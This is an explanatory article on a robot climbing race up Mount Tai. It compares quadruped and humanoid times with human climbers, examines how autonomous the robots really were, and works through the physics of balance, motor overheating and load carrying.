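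The reason for the penalty is unknown. Two minutes doesn't fit Huxiu's list of 50- and 100-second penalties, but it could fit the sliding scale that Sing Tao describes. If Huxiu's list is complete and the official time is right, the nearest possible penalties are 100 and 150 seconds, which would put the climbing time at 42:01 or 41:11. Either would barely change the speed. The reason for the penalty matters more than its exact length, because running off the path is a different kind of failure from needing to be lifted.

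The account of the penalty is also weakly sourced. The business site Caijing (财经网) published almost the same text as 杨 about an hour earlier, under the same headline, with a notice describing it as company publicity. Huxiu repeats the two-minute figure but attributes it to published reports. Unitree was in a position to know the penalty but also had a reason to publicise the faster time. The statement that the A2 ran fully autonomously comes from this publicity text.

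### Who came second

The runner-up was another A2, entered by Shanghai Gaoyi Technology. The reports seem at first to disagree. Chen, speaking as leader of the Beijing Lingyi team, told CCTV News that "our" four robot dogs had taken first and second place in the speed race and second in the load race. DoNews's *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛开赛* (2026), a news brief written by an AI model, instead credits the Shanghai team with both second places.

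The prospectus lists Shanghai Gaoyi as a wholly owned Unitree subsidiary too, which settles the question. Xinhua identifies Chen as a marketing manager at Unitree, so "our" robots most likely meant all of Unitree's. The text that Yang and Caijing published matches the DoNews brief on the Shanghai team, but the brief may have drawn on that text, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The D50 from Lingsi, a Guangdong company, came third, according to 中山网's *3100多级台阶硬核闯关！中山产机器人泰山登顶夺一金二铜* (2026). This version had feet rather than wheels. None of these reports gives a time for second or third place, so the A2's winning margin is unknown. The first two places are good evidence that the A2 suited the course, but both robots came from the company that designed the A2, so the results don't show how well a customer could run one there.

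### The qualifying round

The fastest legged robot had taken much longer a week earlier, in the wet qualifying round on 26 October. GENISOM AI, a Suzhou company known in Chinese as Zhishen (智身科技), won the legged group. According to 快科技, its quadruped reached Zhongtianmen in about an hour and could speed up suddenly at key points such as the ticket gate. Huxiu credits UNIUBI's Cyvet with winning the autonomous speed category in the same round, so there may have been more than one ranking.

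The length of GENISOM's run is uncertain. 快科技 gives 3.8 kilometres for the route from Hongmen but also describes a 3.2-kilometre quadruped course that starts further up, at Wanxianlou. A one-hour run would average 1.06 metres per second on the longer route and 0.89 on the shorter one. The A2's official average in the final was 40 per cent faster than the first speed and 67 per cent faster than the second.

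Different robots ran in the qualifying round and the final, and the qualifying round took place in the rain and was partly a rehearsal, so the difference in results does not necessarily reflect a week's technical progress. GENISOM's quadruped did not finish in the top three of the final speed race.

### Do robots outclimb people?

快科技 claimed in its headline about the qualifying run that the robot dog had left humans far behind. After the final, Xinhua wrote that robots could easily beat people if only climbing speed counted. Li Jinxiang, a marketing manager at GENISOM, agreed that robots were already faster but said they still needed technicians to follow them.

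The table sets the A2's times beside the human estimates:

| Climber | Time to Zhongtianmen | Height gained per second |
|---|---|---|
| Keen climber, CCTV News on 3 November | 40 min | 0.25 m |
| Winning A2, climbing only | 41 min 41 s | 0.24 m |
| Winning A2, official time | 43 min 41 s | 0.23 m |
| Keen climber, CCTV News on 1 November | nearly 1 hour | about 0.17 m |
| Ordinary walker, Zhang | 1.5 to 2 hours | 0.08 to 0.11 m |

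Visitors with average fitness often need more than two hours for the climb, according to 快科技, which would make the A2 nearly three times as fast. But tourists stop to rest and look at the view, and crowds on the stairway can slow them down.

The A2 was comfortably faster than a keen climber by CCTV News' earlier estimate, but 1 minute 41 seconds slower by its later one, even without the penalty. Both estimates are for an unnamed "climbing enthusiast", and CCTV News doesn't explain why the estimate changed or how it arrived at either figure. GENISOM's one-hour run in the qualifying round was about 20 minutes slower than the 40-minute climber.

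A trained mountain runner would be a fairer opponent for the best robots, but none of the race reports include such a runner's time on this stretch. To match the A2, a person would have to climb at about 860 vertical metres per hour for just under 42 minutes. The mountain's own running races are the obvious place to look for someone who can.

Many referees in the qualifying round could not keep up with the robots, and Wang's colleagues had to share the climbing. They had other work to do, but unlike the tourists, they were trying to match the robots' speed. Zhang Guoteng of Shandong University told CCTV News that the winner had been faster than the great majority of human climbers, which is a more careful claim than Xinhua's and fits the figures.

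The typical speed of the robots is harder to judge. Zhang of Global Times wrote that the climb took robots less than an hour, but these reports give only one race-day time for the full quadruped course, the A2's. UNIUBI says its Cyvet took 35 minutes 47 seconds, faster than even the 40-minute climber, but in testing rather than in the race. A typical quadruped may have been much slower than the A2, just as a typical visitor is much slower than a keen climber.

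The comparison also covers only the climb to Zhongtianmen, and a person going to the summit still has to climb the Eighteen Bends stairway. Chen told CCTV News that in future the team hoped to reach Nantianmen, the gate at the top of that stairway.

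## UNIUBI's Cyvet and how much the robots did by themselves

The Hangzhou company UNIUBI says its 15-kilogram quadruped, Cyvet, autonomously climbed the full course from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen in 35 minutes 47 seconds in a test. This is the fastest published time for a robot on the full course, though Cyvet did not finish in the top three in the race.

UNIUBI was founded in 2014 and began with face recognition. It first showed Cyvet in July 2026. 凤凰网's *宇泛四足机器人“灵猫”亮相WRC2026* (2026) gives the company's figures, which say the robot can carry 20 kilograms and run for five and a half hours on a charge. By August it could also clear a one-metre high jump. Wang Tao, UNIUBI's chief technology officer, said in 智东西's *30天闪电进化！对话宇泛智能CTO* (2026) that the hardware had hardly changed in between, so the new skills came from software. However, jumps test the legs and the walking controller, and a robot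 can do them without tracking its position.

### A test time without a race time

Cyvet averaged 1.8 metres per second in the test run, about 16 per cent faster than the winning A2 if the A2's penalty is excluded. This was Cyvet's best result in testing, and UNIUBI doesn't give the number of attempts, the weather or how crowded the stairs were. The best of several attempts will usually be faster than a single run on a fixed day.

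The company also compared the robot with professional climbing companions, who accompany visitors up Mount Tai. They need about 40 to 45 minutes for the same stretch, according to *最小参赛机器人征战泰山！*, a report for the Beijing News (程, 2026). The A2's time falls within this range, which is a better yardstick than an ordinary tourist's time.

On the evening of the race, 钛媒体's *宇泛“灵猫”完成3.9公里山地全自主通行* reported that Cyvet had covered the whole route during the competition with no remote control, preset trajectory or battery change. It repeated the test time but gave no time for the competition run. The competition period included the qualifying round a week earlier, so the run may not have taken place on race day.

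If Cyvet had repeated its test time in the final, it would have beaten the A2's official time by nearly eight minutes. Assuming the referees accepted it as fully autonomous, it would have needed about that much in penalties to lose. So it was probably much slower on the day, or did not complete an official run, but the published results don't show which.

The qualifying round doesn't support the 35:47 time either. 程 reports that Cyvet came first in autonomous speed, but if GENISOM's one-hour run was the fastest that day, Cyvet took at least an hour too. The rain and a possibly different course could explain a slow run, but coming first in those conditions isn't evidence that Cyvet was much faster in others.

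The claim about the battery is easier to believe, because the 36-minute climb took only about a ninth of the running time that UNIUBI advertises. Cyvet could use several times as much power as in ordinary walking and still finish on one charge.

### How Cyvet finds its way

Cyvet builds its map of the stairway with lidar, according to Zhang. The sensor sends out a pulse of laser light and times its return:

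distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2

A pulse that comes back after 20 billionths of a second has hit something 3 metres away. Many such measurements in different directions make up the point cloud.

The robot also has to know where it is on the map. 智东西 lists SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, among the software that UNIUBI develops itself. SLAM programs build a map and work out the robot's position on it at the same time. UNIUBI hasn't explained its version, but a common method slides and turns each new scan until it fits the map as closely as possible. In mathematical terms, it looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

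Σ |R pᵢ + t − mᵢ|²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and mᵢ is the nearest point on the map. Suppose the robot's estimated position puts a wall 2.3 metres ahead, but the lidar measures 2 metres. If the wall hasn't moved, the robot must be 30 centimetres further forward than it thought, and the program corrects the estimate.

Tourists make this harder because they aren't on the team's map and they hide the mapped walls and steps. UNIUBI's team spent two weeks on the mountain adapting the software to wet steps and people crossing the path, according to 钛媒体.

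Once the robot knows its position, a planning program picks a path and sends speed and direction commands to the walking controller. "No preset trajectory" means only that the robot has no fixed path to follow. It can still carry a complete map of the stairway and use it to plan its own path.

### Four degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" can therefore describe quite different abilities:

| Degree | What the robot does | What people do |
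|---|---|---|
| Steered | Balances and places its feet | Set speed and direction throughout |
| Map-following | Also locates itself on a stored map and follows a route | Map the path beforehand |
| Obstacle-avoiding | Also detects and goes round things that aren't on the map | Map the path beforehand |
| Exploring | Finds its way up a path it has no map of, including junctions and dead ends | Name the destination |

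The evidence that Cyvet followed a map is reasonably good. UNIUBI described the map, the team had two weeks to make and test it, and the robot won a category for autonomous speed. Cyvet plausibly avoided obstacles by itself too, since the team worked on that specifically, but the evidence comes from the company's statements. Nothing suggests that Cyvet explored an unknown path.

The other teams also knew the mountain from the practice sessions and the qualifying round, so the race could not have tested how well the robots explore unfamiliar terrain. According to Huxiu, several teams mapped the route beforehand with lidar and cameras, then combined the map with live sensing during the climb.

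People still steered many of the humanoids, and Xinhua's English-language report describes some robots as heavily dependent on their operators. The quadrupeds varied more. Unitree says the winning A2 ran fully autonomously, while a technician steered another quadruped while running. No source gives figures for how many robots were steered and how many ran autonomously.

Some robots also had collisions that good obstacle avoidance should have prevented. One robot dog in the speed race couldn't stop and ran into a shop beside the path, according to *科技攀登 “挑山工”托底* (2026) on the Shandong news site 齐鲁网. 凤凰网山东 photographed another that had knocked over equipment at the side of the course. Neither outlet identifies the robot or says who or what was steering, so either the navigation program or a person could have caused the collision.

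Li Jinxiang of GENISOM told Xinhua that robots will have to work without close-range human control before they can do much in transport, inspection or rescue. He thought this would take much more data and training.

### Ropes, water spray and new feet

A robot that chooses its own path can still need people to cool it down or change its feet, and people did both on Mount Tai.

Some humanoids wore safety ropes in case they lost their balance, and some robots needed a rope to pull them up steep sections, according to 凤凰网山东. The difference is whether the rope is tight. A slack rope adds nothing until the robot falls, while a tight one does part of the climbing. Take an invented case of a 35-kilogram humanoid on a 30-degree slope. The part of its weight that pulls it back down the slope is

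35 × 9.81 × sin 30° ≈ 172 newtons.

A person pulling up the slope with 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold a 5-kilogram bag, supplies nearly 30 per cent of that. The pull can also stop the robot from tipping backwards. A rope held as a precaution can become real assistance within a second, so a referee would have to watch it continuously.

Other robots needed water spray to keep cool during long runs. Evaporating 100 grams of water absorbs about 240,000 joules, roughly the energy it takes to lift the A2 up the entire course. Much of the spray would run off before it evaporated, but even a small bottle could noticeably cool a hot motor.

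The stone also wore down the robots' feet. Some teams fitted anti-slip covers, and others replaced foot parts during the climb. Li told Xinhua that GENISOM's robot in the load race restarted twice because its motors had overheated, but he didn't say whether someone had to restart it by hand.

At Doumugong, porters carried down humanoids that had finished or were in too poor a state to go on, according to 齐鲁网, so those robots didn't have to walk back down. The outlet also reported that when one robot slipped and fell, nobody stopped the run, and the robot slowly corrected its posture using its own software.

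All these examples come from photographs and brief descriptions, which show that people helped in many ways, but not how often, or how many robots finished without help. Hands-on help could add 50 or 100 seconds to a robot's time, according to Huxiu, but it is unclear from the accounts which ropes, sprays or repairs led to a penalty.

### Why a video isn't enough

A video of a robot climbing stairs mainly shows its walking controller, which works the same way whether a navigation program or a person with a handset is steering. Huxiu similarly says that viewers can't reliably tell from footage of robots reaching the top whether they climbed autonomously or with remote control or other human help.

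A person running behind a robot with a handset may be steering it, or may only be ready to stop it in an emergency. 齐鲁网 reported that navigation engineers and other team members followed their robots in relays during the speed race, but their presence doesn't prove that they were steering. If nobody is visible, the operator may be outside the picture.

Short clips are also weak evidence that a robot climbed by itself. Thirty seconds of film covers just over 1 per cent of the A2's climb, and an operator could take over at one difficult bend and leave the rest to the robot. Viewers can't tell from the film either whether the robot is following a stored map or exploring.

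A log of every speed and direction command, with its time and source, would show who was steering. To test obstacle avoidance, the organisers could put a few objects on the path after the teams had finished mapping it, and see whether the robots went round them without help.

### Fibre, base stations and a generator

China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, laid nearly 10 kilometres of optical fibre along the course and set up 11 Wi-Fi hubs and four wireless base stations, according to Huxiu. There was also a 500-kilowatt generator vehicle. Much of this equipment was there for television, so its presence doesn't show that the robots depended on all of it.

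吕 (2026), in *国网泰安供电公司：5G+智慧赋能 护航首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛*, lists what the local power company supplied with electricity: CCTV's broadcast van and a large stage screen at Hongmen, and cameras and sound equipment at Doumugong, Hutiange and Zhongtianmen. The list doesn't include robot charging. The van had a double mains connection, a battery backup and an emergency generator. The company sent out staff 127 times, counting each person on each occasion, and vehicles 56 times.

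The generator was also far too big for the robots alone. At full output, it could produce the energy in the A2's 907-watt-hour battery pack in less than seven seconds, and enough for 90 such packs in about ten minutes. Charging batteries can't be why the organisers needed 500 kilowatts, though teams may have used the same supply for it.

It is harder to tell how much of the communications network served the robots. Huxiu says that the support primarily served the race and the broadcast, but doesn't give the share for each. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, China Unicom reserved 100 of the venue's 300 megahertz of radio bandwidth for the robots and kept their traffic separate from the media's and the public's, according to Xinhua's *从人形机器人运动会看新一代通信网建设* (2026). A Huawei executive said there that even a brief change in the signal could send a robot off course, though Huawei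 sells this kind of equipment and has an interest in saying so.

The delay on that network was under 30 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 centimetres in that time, which is tolerable for steering. But a walking controller like ANYmal's issues new commands every 20 milliseconds, so a robot that relied on the network for balance would always react late. The robots at Mount Tai almost certainly controlled their balance on board too. UNIUBI says that Cyvet can also sense its surroundings and make decisions without a network. The operators' jogging suggests that they steered mostly over short-range links, since they could have stayed at the bottom with a video screen if they had used 5G.

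### Did autonomy change the ranking?

The organisers adjusted times in the quadruped speed race for autonomy, but outsiders can't tell what difference this made. Xinhua's results report gives the winners' official times but not their control modes, weights or unadjusted times. The A2's climbing time and control mode are public only because 杨 and other outlets published Unitree's account.

The effect could have been large. Suppose again that full autonomy had a weight of 1 and remote control a weight of 1.2, and that the organisers added penalties afterwards. A remote-controlled robot with no penalties would have needed to climb in less than 36 minutes 24 seconds to beat the A2's 43:41. One that took 38 minutes would have reached Zhongtianmen nearly four minutes faster than the A2 and still lost. With a weight of 1.02, it would have won easily. The official results are consistent with either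 weight, so the A2 may not have been the fastest robot on the mountain.

Checking the ranking would require the climbing time, penalties, control mode and weight of every robot, including those that lost. Some of this may be in the teams' files. Robots that completed an official course could get a quality report from two national testing centres, according to *这场机器人“野外求生”大赛，为什么选泰山？* (2026), a commentary from CCTV's finance channel (央视财经). The commentary doesn't mention whether those reports record who or what was steering.

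## The humanoid race and the robot that overheated

GENISOM AI's NE01 won the humanoid race, climbing the 1.6 kilometres from Hongmen to Doumugong in 27 minutes 26 seconds. It was the first humanoid to finish, at 11:24 a.m., according to 凤凰网山东. It then climbed the optional stretch to Hutiange in another 55 minutes 34 seconds and won the separate award for that stretch, Xinhua reported. The E1 from Shandong Yobotics came second in the main race in 36 minutes 18 seconds, according to Zhang.

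The race reports describe several falls and one withdrawal among the humanoids, but none gives the number that started or finished. These incidents could have involved most of the field or a small part of it, so the withdrawal rate can't be compared with that of the Beijing half-marathon for humanoids in April. About half of the 124 entrants withdrew from that race, according to TUM (2026), the Technical University of Munich, which had a robot in it. It is also unclear whether the published humanoid times for Mount Tai include penalties.

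The E1 stands 1.38 metres tall and weighs 39 kilograms, Global Times reported. Yobotics calls it Xingzhe Taishan, or "Walker Taishan", and had already entered robots of that name in several contests. 齐鲁网's *夺金！优宝特机器人夺得第二届世界人形机器人运动会拔河比赛冠军* (2026) reports that one broke an arm in a 1,500-metre race in 2025 but still finished. An upgraded version completed the April half-marathon and won a tug-of-war in August. On Mount Tai the E1 took about a third longer than NE01. The reports don't describe NE01's design in enough detail to explain the gap.

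### Why 27 minutes and 43 minutes don't compare

The humanoid's 27:26 looks faster than the quadruped's 43:41, but Huxiu warns against ranking one against the other, because the shortened humanoid course had only about a fifth of the steps. Dividing by distance and by steps gives a better picture:

| Robot and route | Time | Metres per second | Stone steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NE01, Hongmen to Doumugong | 27:26 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
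| E1, Hongmen to Doumugong | 36:18 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| NE01, Doumugong to Hutiange | 55:34 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| A2 quadruped, Hongmen to Zhongtianmen, climbing only | 41:41 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

Even these averages mix level paving with stairs. On the upper stretch, NE01 covered about half as many metres per second as before but more steps per second, because the steps are closer together there. Neither column alone shows whether it was climbing better or worse.

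Assuming a speed for level ground gives a rough split between the time spent walking on the level and the time added by the steps. If NE01 walked at 1.5 metres per second, the lower stretch would have taken 1,067 seconds without any steps. The remaining 579 seconds, spread over 600 steps, come to about one extra second per step. The same calculation for the upper stretch gives about one and a half seconds. The steps were slower on the upper stretch if the level speed was below about 2.9 metres per second, which is probably faster than NE01 walked. The upper steps may have been harder, or the robot may have slowed down or stopped for cooling or a new battery.

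The best comparison with the A2 is over the whole route to Hutiange. NE01's two times add up to exactly 83 minutes, excluding any pause at Doumugong. The A2 reached Zhongtianmen, 1,000 steps beyond Hutiange, in less than 42 minutes, so it must have been more than twice as fast as NE01 over the same route.

If NE01 had continued to Zhongtianmen at 0.45 steps per second, it would have climbed the last 1,000 steps in 37 minutes and finished in two hours, about as long as an ordinary visitor needs. This estimate is generous because the last flight is the densest and the robot would have reached it after 83 minutes of climbing.

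### Balancing on two feet

To stand still, a humanoid has to keep its centre of mass above its area of support. Each time it lifts a foot, that area shrinks to the sole of the other foot, or to the part of that sole that fits on the step.

The tipping formula for the A2's crouch also applies here, with the length or width of the sole in place of the distance between the front and hind feet. The upright quadruped in that example tipped at about 34 degrees. Now take a humanoid about the size of the E1, with its centre of mass 70 centimetres up and a foot 20 centimetres long and 8 centimetres wide (these figures are assumptions):

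- Standing on the whole foot, it tips forwards or backwards at about 8 degrees.
- With only half the length of the foot on the step, it tips at about 4 degrees.
- It tips sideways at little more than 3 degrees.

A walking humanoid goes past these limits on purpose. It starts to fall forwards and puts the other foot down in time to catch itself. How much time it has depends on how quickly a small lean grows. For a body on a fixed point of support, the distance x between the centre of mass and the point above the support grows roughly as

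x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/z))

where x₀ is the distance at the start, t the time in seconds, g the acceleration due to gravity and z the height of the centre of mass. The function cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. With z at 70 centimetres, an error of 2 centimetres becomes nearly 7 after half a second and 20 after 0.8 seconds. The robot has to get its other foot to the right place before then, and on a stairway the right place may be the edge of a step.

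A lower body falls faster. With the centre of mass at 45 centimetres, the same 2-centimetre offset grows to more than 10 centimetres in half a second. The quadruped's advantage is that it seldom starts to fall. Even when it trots, the two feet on the ground are far apart, and the other two can come down on either side.

The single leg also carries more weight. When the E1 stands on one foot, that leg supports about 383 newtons, while each leg supports 206 newtons when the slightly heavier A2 stands on two. Xing Li, an algorithm engineer at GENISOM, told Xinhua that the many differently shaped steps severely tested a humanoid's balance. Zhou Tong of Yobotics told Xinhua that at every step the robot has to work out how high the stone is, whether there is enough room for its foot and how to shift its body to avoid falling.

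### Cameras on the chest

A camera on a humanoid's head shows what is far ahead but misses the ground near the feet. CCTV News reported that many teams moved their cameras to the chest before the race to get a closer view of the steps.

The benefit is easy to estimate. On a rising stairway, the nearest point a camera can see is at a horizontal distance of

d = h ÷ (tan a + tan s)

Here h is the camera's height above the robot's feet, a is the angle of its lowest line of sight below the horizontal, and s is the slope of the stairs. If the lowest line of sight points 60 degrees down and the steps are 20 centimetres high and 25 deep, the nearest ground a head camera at 1.3 metres can see is 51 centimetres ahead, so the first two steps are hidden. A chest camera at 95 centimetres can see the ground from 38 centimetres ahead, halfway across the second step.

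A camera like this one would still have some blind spot after the move, although CCTV News claimed it had none. Tilting the camera further down would shrink the blind spot but show less of the path ahead, which the robot needs for choosing its way round bends and people. A program can also store the positions of steps that the camera captured a moment earlier, as long as it tracks the robot's movement accurately.

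### Falls and broken parts

A humanoid wearing a bandana collapsed on the cobbles, and engineers rushed in to repair it. Another fell down a flight of stairs and came to rest beside a rubbish bin. Both descriptions come from AFP's report on CBS News, which doesn't identify the robots.

The first robot to finish swayed and staggered on the last steps, at times going one step up and three back, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树机器人登泰山“中暑”，被担架抬走* (2026), a technology report that draws on Jimu News (极目新闻). If "first" refers to the first humanoid to finish, this was NE01, the eventual winner. Another robot finished with its operator leading it by a rope round its neck.

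Zhang Weimin, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who also chairs a robotics company, thought the robots' main weakness was adapting to irregular ground without human help. Science and Technology Daily's *机器人登泰山“中暑”暴露哪些短板* (2026) quotes Zhang as saying that sensing, the choice of footholds, control of contact forces and whole-body balance did not yet work together well enough. That would explain why robots stumbled, stepped back and kept stopping. Zhang also said a robot that needs holding all the way to the finish is at a different technical level from one that completes the task and returns safely by itself.

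Better balance would not have prevented mechanical failures such as the snapped foot screws that Zhang Guoteng described on one humanoid. Huxiu reports that in earlier testing GENISOM's team repeatedly damaged a "foot chain", probably part of the mechanism that moves the foot, but doesn't specify whether this was on NE01 or another robot.

Narrow steps put an unusual load on these parts. When only the front of the foot lands on the stone, the upward force acts well ahead of the ankle. If the E1 stands with this force 10 centimetres in front of its ankle, the joint has to resist about 38 newton-metres. The load also repeats at every stride, and a humanoid that advances 35 centimetres each time it puts a foot down lands on each foot about 2,300 times in 1.6 kilometres. Repeated loading can crack metal that would easily withstand the same load once, so fatigue is a plausible cause of the broken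 screws, though nobody has published an examination of them.

CCTV News followed a team from Shandong University's school of control science and engineering through its last preparations. Li Zhongzheng, a student in the team, said they had put shoes on their robot because the route had slippery ground, and slopes and stairs in both directions. Near the start, the robot needed two attempts to get past a steep place, for which Li gave a measurement of 18 or 19 centimetres. If that was the depth of a step, a longer foot could not have fitted on it.

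CCTV News doesn't say which event this robot entered. It was most likely the humanoid race, because the robot's speed on level ground was 1.1 metres per second even after the software update, which would be very slow for a racing quadruped. At that speed, the full quadruped course would take an hour, not counting the extra time for the stairs. But this is a guess, since the robot could also have been a quadruped in the load race. Li called the result the team's best in several days but didn't give a time.

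### The G1 on the stretcher

The best-known failure of the day involved a Unitree G1, the small humanoid that Zhu and colleagues had used for their stair tests. The company Yongda Zhicheng (永达智诚) had entered the robot. Its operator described it as the developer version of the G1, the same model that had performed in China's televised Spring Festival Gala. It overheated partway through the race, and the operator withdrew it for safety. Staff then carried it down the mountain on a stretcher, according to 凤凰网科技.

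Science and Technology Daily reported that "Unitree robot withdraws from Mount Tai race because of overheating" became a trending topic on the social network Weibo. Unitree had not entered the robot, although the wording suggests it had. Huxiu explains that the entry was an independent team's adaptation of the G1. Developers buy this version to run their own software on it, and different software can make the same legs work much harder. No report describes what Yongda Zhicheng had changed, so it is impossible to tell how much the hardware or the adaptation contributed to the overheating.

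The G1's withdrawal shows that it couldn't continue safely. The stretcher in the photographs is weaker evidence of a breakdown than it seems, because porters also carried down humanoids that had finished, according to 齐鲁网.

凤凰网科技 also describes only the full 3.9-kilometre, 3,100-step course, so readers may think the G1 failed partway up a much longer climb. If the G1 was still on the compulsory humanoid course, it overheated before Doumugong, within about the first 600 steps. The report leaves out where it stopped, how long it had been walking and which component was too hot.

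Withdrawing the overheated robot was a sensible precaution. A hot motor may lose power or shut down to prevent damage, and a humanoid whose knee gives way on a stairway can fall a long way and hit someone. A quadruped, by contrast, can lie down while its motors cool. GENISOM's load carrier overheated twice but restarted and completed its course.

### Why a bent knee gets hot

The robot produced heat faster than it could get rid of it, an unnamed expert at the China Centre for Information Industry Development, a government research institute, told Science and Technology Daily. The expert said the weather was not the cause. Joint motors heat up most when loads are high, joints move slowly and posture constantly changes, according to the expert, and a humanoid on Mount Tai faces all of these conditions.

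The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. The heat produced there is proportional to the square of the current:

torque = k × current

heat per second = resistance × current² = resistance × (torque ÷ k)²

The constant k depends on the motor's design.

The second formula does not include the joint's speed. A motor's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its speed, so a joint that holds still against a load does no mechanical work, and all the power in its windings becomes heat. When a robot stands on a bent knee, for example, it lifts nothing, but its knee motor has to keep pushing to stop the leg from folding.

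On level ground, a robot can reduce the torque by straightening its legs, as people do when they stand. It can't do this on stairs, because the front leg has to bend to reach the next step and then carry the body while still bent.

For a worked example, take a humanoid that weighs 35 kilograms, with a thigh and a shin 30 centimetres long. Assume that the whole weight acts straight down from the hip to the ankle of one leg. If h is the distance from hip to ankle in metres, the knee sticks out from this line by

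√(0.30² − (h/2)²)

Assume also that the knee motor works through a 15-to-1 gearbox without losses, that k is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, and that the windings have a resistance of 0.1 ohms. The two postures then compare as follows:

| | Slightly bent knee | Foot on a step 20 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Hip to ankle | 56 cm | 40 cm |
| Knee's distance from the line of force | 11 cm | 22 cm |
| Knee torque | 38 newton-metres | 76 newton-metres |
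| Motor current | 25 amperes | 50 amperes |
| Heat in the windings | 63 watts | 254 watts |

Raising the robot by 20 centimetres takes only 69 joules of useful work. At 254 watts, the knee motor gives off that much heat in just over a quarter of a second. If the robot hesitates for one second with its weight on the bent leg, the motor gives off nearly four times as much energy in heat as the step requires. Stumbling and stopping to find a foothold therefore heat the motors as well as slow the robot down.

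### Four minutes and twenty-seven minutes

The temperature depends on how long this goes on. If a motor produces a steady average heat P, its rise above the air temperature is approximately

rise = P × r × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where r is the number of degrees by which each watt eventually warms the motor, t is the time since it started from cold, and T is a time constant that depends on the motor's size and cooling.

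In the example, the torque falls as the knee straightens, and each leg spends about half its time without a load. An average of 70 watts is then reasonable for continuous stairs. Suppose that r is 1.5 degrees per watt, T is 10 minutes and the air is at 15 °C:

- After 4 minutes, the motor is at about 50 °C.
- After 17 minutes, it reaches 100 °C.
- After 27 minutes, NE01's winning time, it is at about 113 °C.

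If the motor's limit is 100 °C, this robot will pass a four-minute test easily but overheat in the race. Zhu and colleagues' longest test of their G1 lasted four minutes. Tests of this length are good for finding errors in balance and foot placement, but they end before heat becomes a problem.

A small improvement in cooling can make a large difference near the limit. If r were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the temperature would level off at 99 °C and the robot could climb until its battery ran out. But the calculation leaves out the rise in copper's resistance, which is about 0.4 per cent per degree, so a winding that is 100 degrees hotter produces about 40 per cent more heat for the same torque.

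These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of the G1. The course to Doumugong also had long stretches without stairs, where the knees worked less hard. An engineer would need the record of motor currents and temperatures from Yongda Zhicheng's robot to find out what happened to it.

### Light joints and sustained force

Unitree lists local air cooling and a battery life of about two hours for the G1, according to Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper cautions that this doesn't mean the robot can climb continuously for two hours. In the example above, the motor reaches its limit in about a seventh of that time, so a bigger battery would only have added weight.

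The expert from the research institute described a design trade-off. For quick, agile movement, engineers pack the motor, gearbox and sensors into a small, light joint. Long climbs require motors that can sustain a high output, with better cooling and more stored energy, which tend to add size and weight. Small, light joints suit stage performances because the ground is flat, the movements are rehearsed, and each difficult movement is over quickly.

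Extra weight is a particular problem because motor heat rises with the square of torque. If a cooling system makes a robot 10 per cent heavier, the same motors must produce 10 per cent more torque and give off 21 per cent more heat. The system has to remove that extra heat before it brings any benefit.

A different gearbox is another option. Doubling the gear ratio halves the torque the motor has to supply, which cuts the heat to a quarter. But it also halves the joint's top speed, which is a handicap when a robot has half a second to get its foot under its falling body. High gearing also makes a leg harder for outside forces to move, so more of each impact goes through the gears.

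Some suppliers sell cooling systems separately. Global Times mentions Wenqing Intelligent Control, a Shanghai company that uses air and liquid cooling to keep components at a stable temperature during long, demanding work. The report doesn't identify any robot at Mount Tai that used its systems. The water spray that some teams relied on also cooled the robots and added no weight to them, but a person had to walk alongside.

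Software could also reduce the heat. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Science and Technology Daily that a robot with warming joints has to decide where to put its foot next and whether to slow down, change its gait or rest. This requires the walking controller to work with the systems that manage temperature and the battery.

The training method behind ANYmal's hike would need changes to produce such behaviour. Its penalty for high torque discourages some heating, but its discount factor would shrink a penalty for overheating ten minutes later to practically zero. A designer could instead penalise heat as the motors produce it. The policy could also receive each motor's temperature as an input and learn to put less load on a hot knee before the motor shut down.

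## Carrying loads: the egg and watermelon race and the exoskeletons

The cargo in the load race included watermelons, eggs, bottled water, instant noodles and thermos flasks, the kind of supplies porters bring up Mount Tai for tourists. Lingsi's D50 won, covering the 3.3 kilometres to Hutiange in 1 hour 51 minutes 29 seconds, according to Xinhua.

That is 28 minutes longer than the humanoid NE01 took for its two stretches over the same ground, even though quadrupeds are normally much faster on stairs. The D50 averaged 0.49 metres per second, less than a third of the unloaded A2's speed on the full course. Loading and unloading probably took some of the D50's time. Every ten minutes it spent standing at a task point would put its walking speed about 10 per cent above that average.

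### How much the robots carried

Reports of the race give very different weights for the loads. CCTV News said the rules required each robot to carry its own weight in goods. But reporters from 极目新闻, who watched the teams load up, saw several robots set off with two 5-kilogram watermelons and two 1.5-kilogram trays of eggs, or 13 kilograms in total. That is close to the weight of a very small quadruped like Cyvet but far below that of an industrial one.

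Unitree's B2, which came second, carried 66 kilograms of goods, or 74 with the frame that held them, according to 杨. The figure comes from the same company publicity as the A2's penalty and applies only to the stretch from Wanxianlou to Doumugong. By the official distances, that stretch is about 900 metres long and has some 300 steps, roughly a quarter of the route's length and a seventh of its steps.

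Both accounts could be right, because the robots took on and dropped off goods along the way. Chen Xiyun, who led the Beijing Lingyi team, told CCTV News that a robot had to take four cases of water, four cases of noodles and four thermos flasks. If a case holds 24 half-litre bottles, the water alone weighs 48 kilograms, and the whole list could plausibly come to 66. The eggs and watermelons may have been the cargo for another part of the course. None of the reports gives the winner's load at any point, so they don't show how much work the D50 did in its 1 hour 51 minutes.

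People loaded the robots at the start, because an ordinary quadruped has no arm to lift a crate onto its flat back. People presumably handled the goods at the task points too. The race therefore tested the robots' carrying and the teams' packing, but not all of a porter's job.

### The D50 and its wheeled relative

Lingsi (灵锶智能 in Chinese) uses the English name LINXAI in its product brochure (灵锶智能, 2026). The brochure lists a continuous load of 50 kilograms for the D50 and a brief maximum of 100. It gives a running time of five and a half hours without a load and two and a half with one.

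The winning run took about three quarters of that loaded running time, while the A2's climb took only about a seventh of its unloaded running time. Climbing stairs also takes more energy than walking on level ground. The battery was therefore a much tighter limit in the load race than in the speed race, unless the team changed it on the way.

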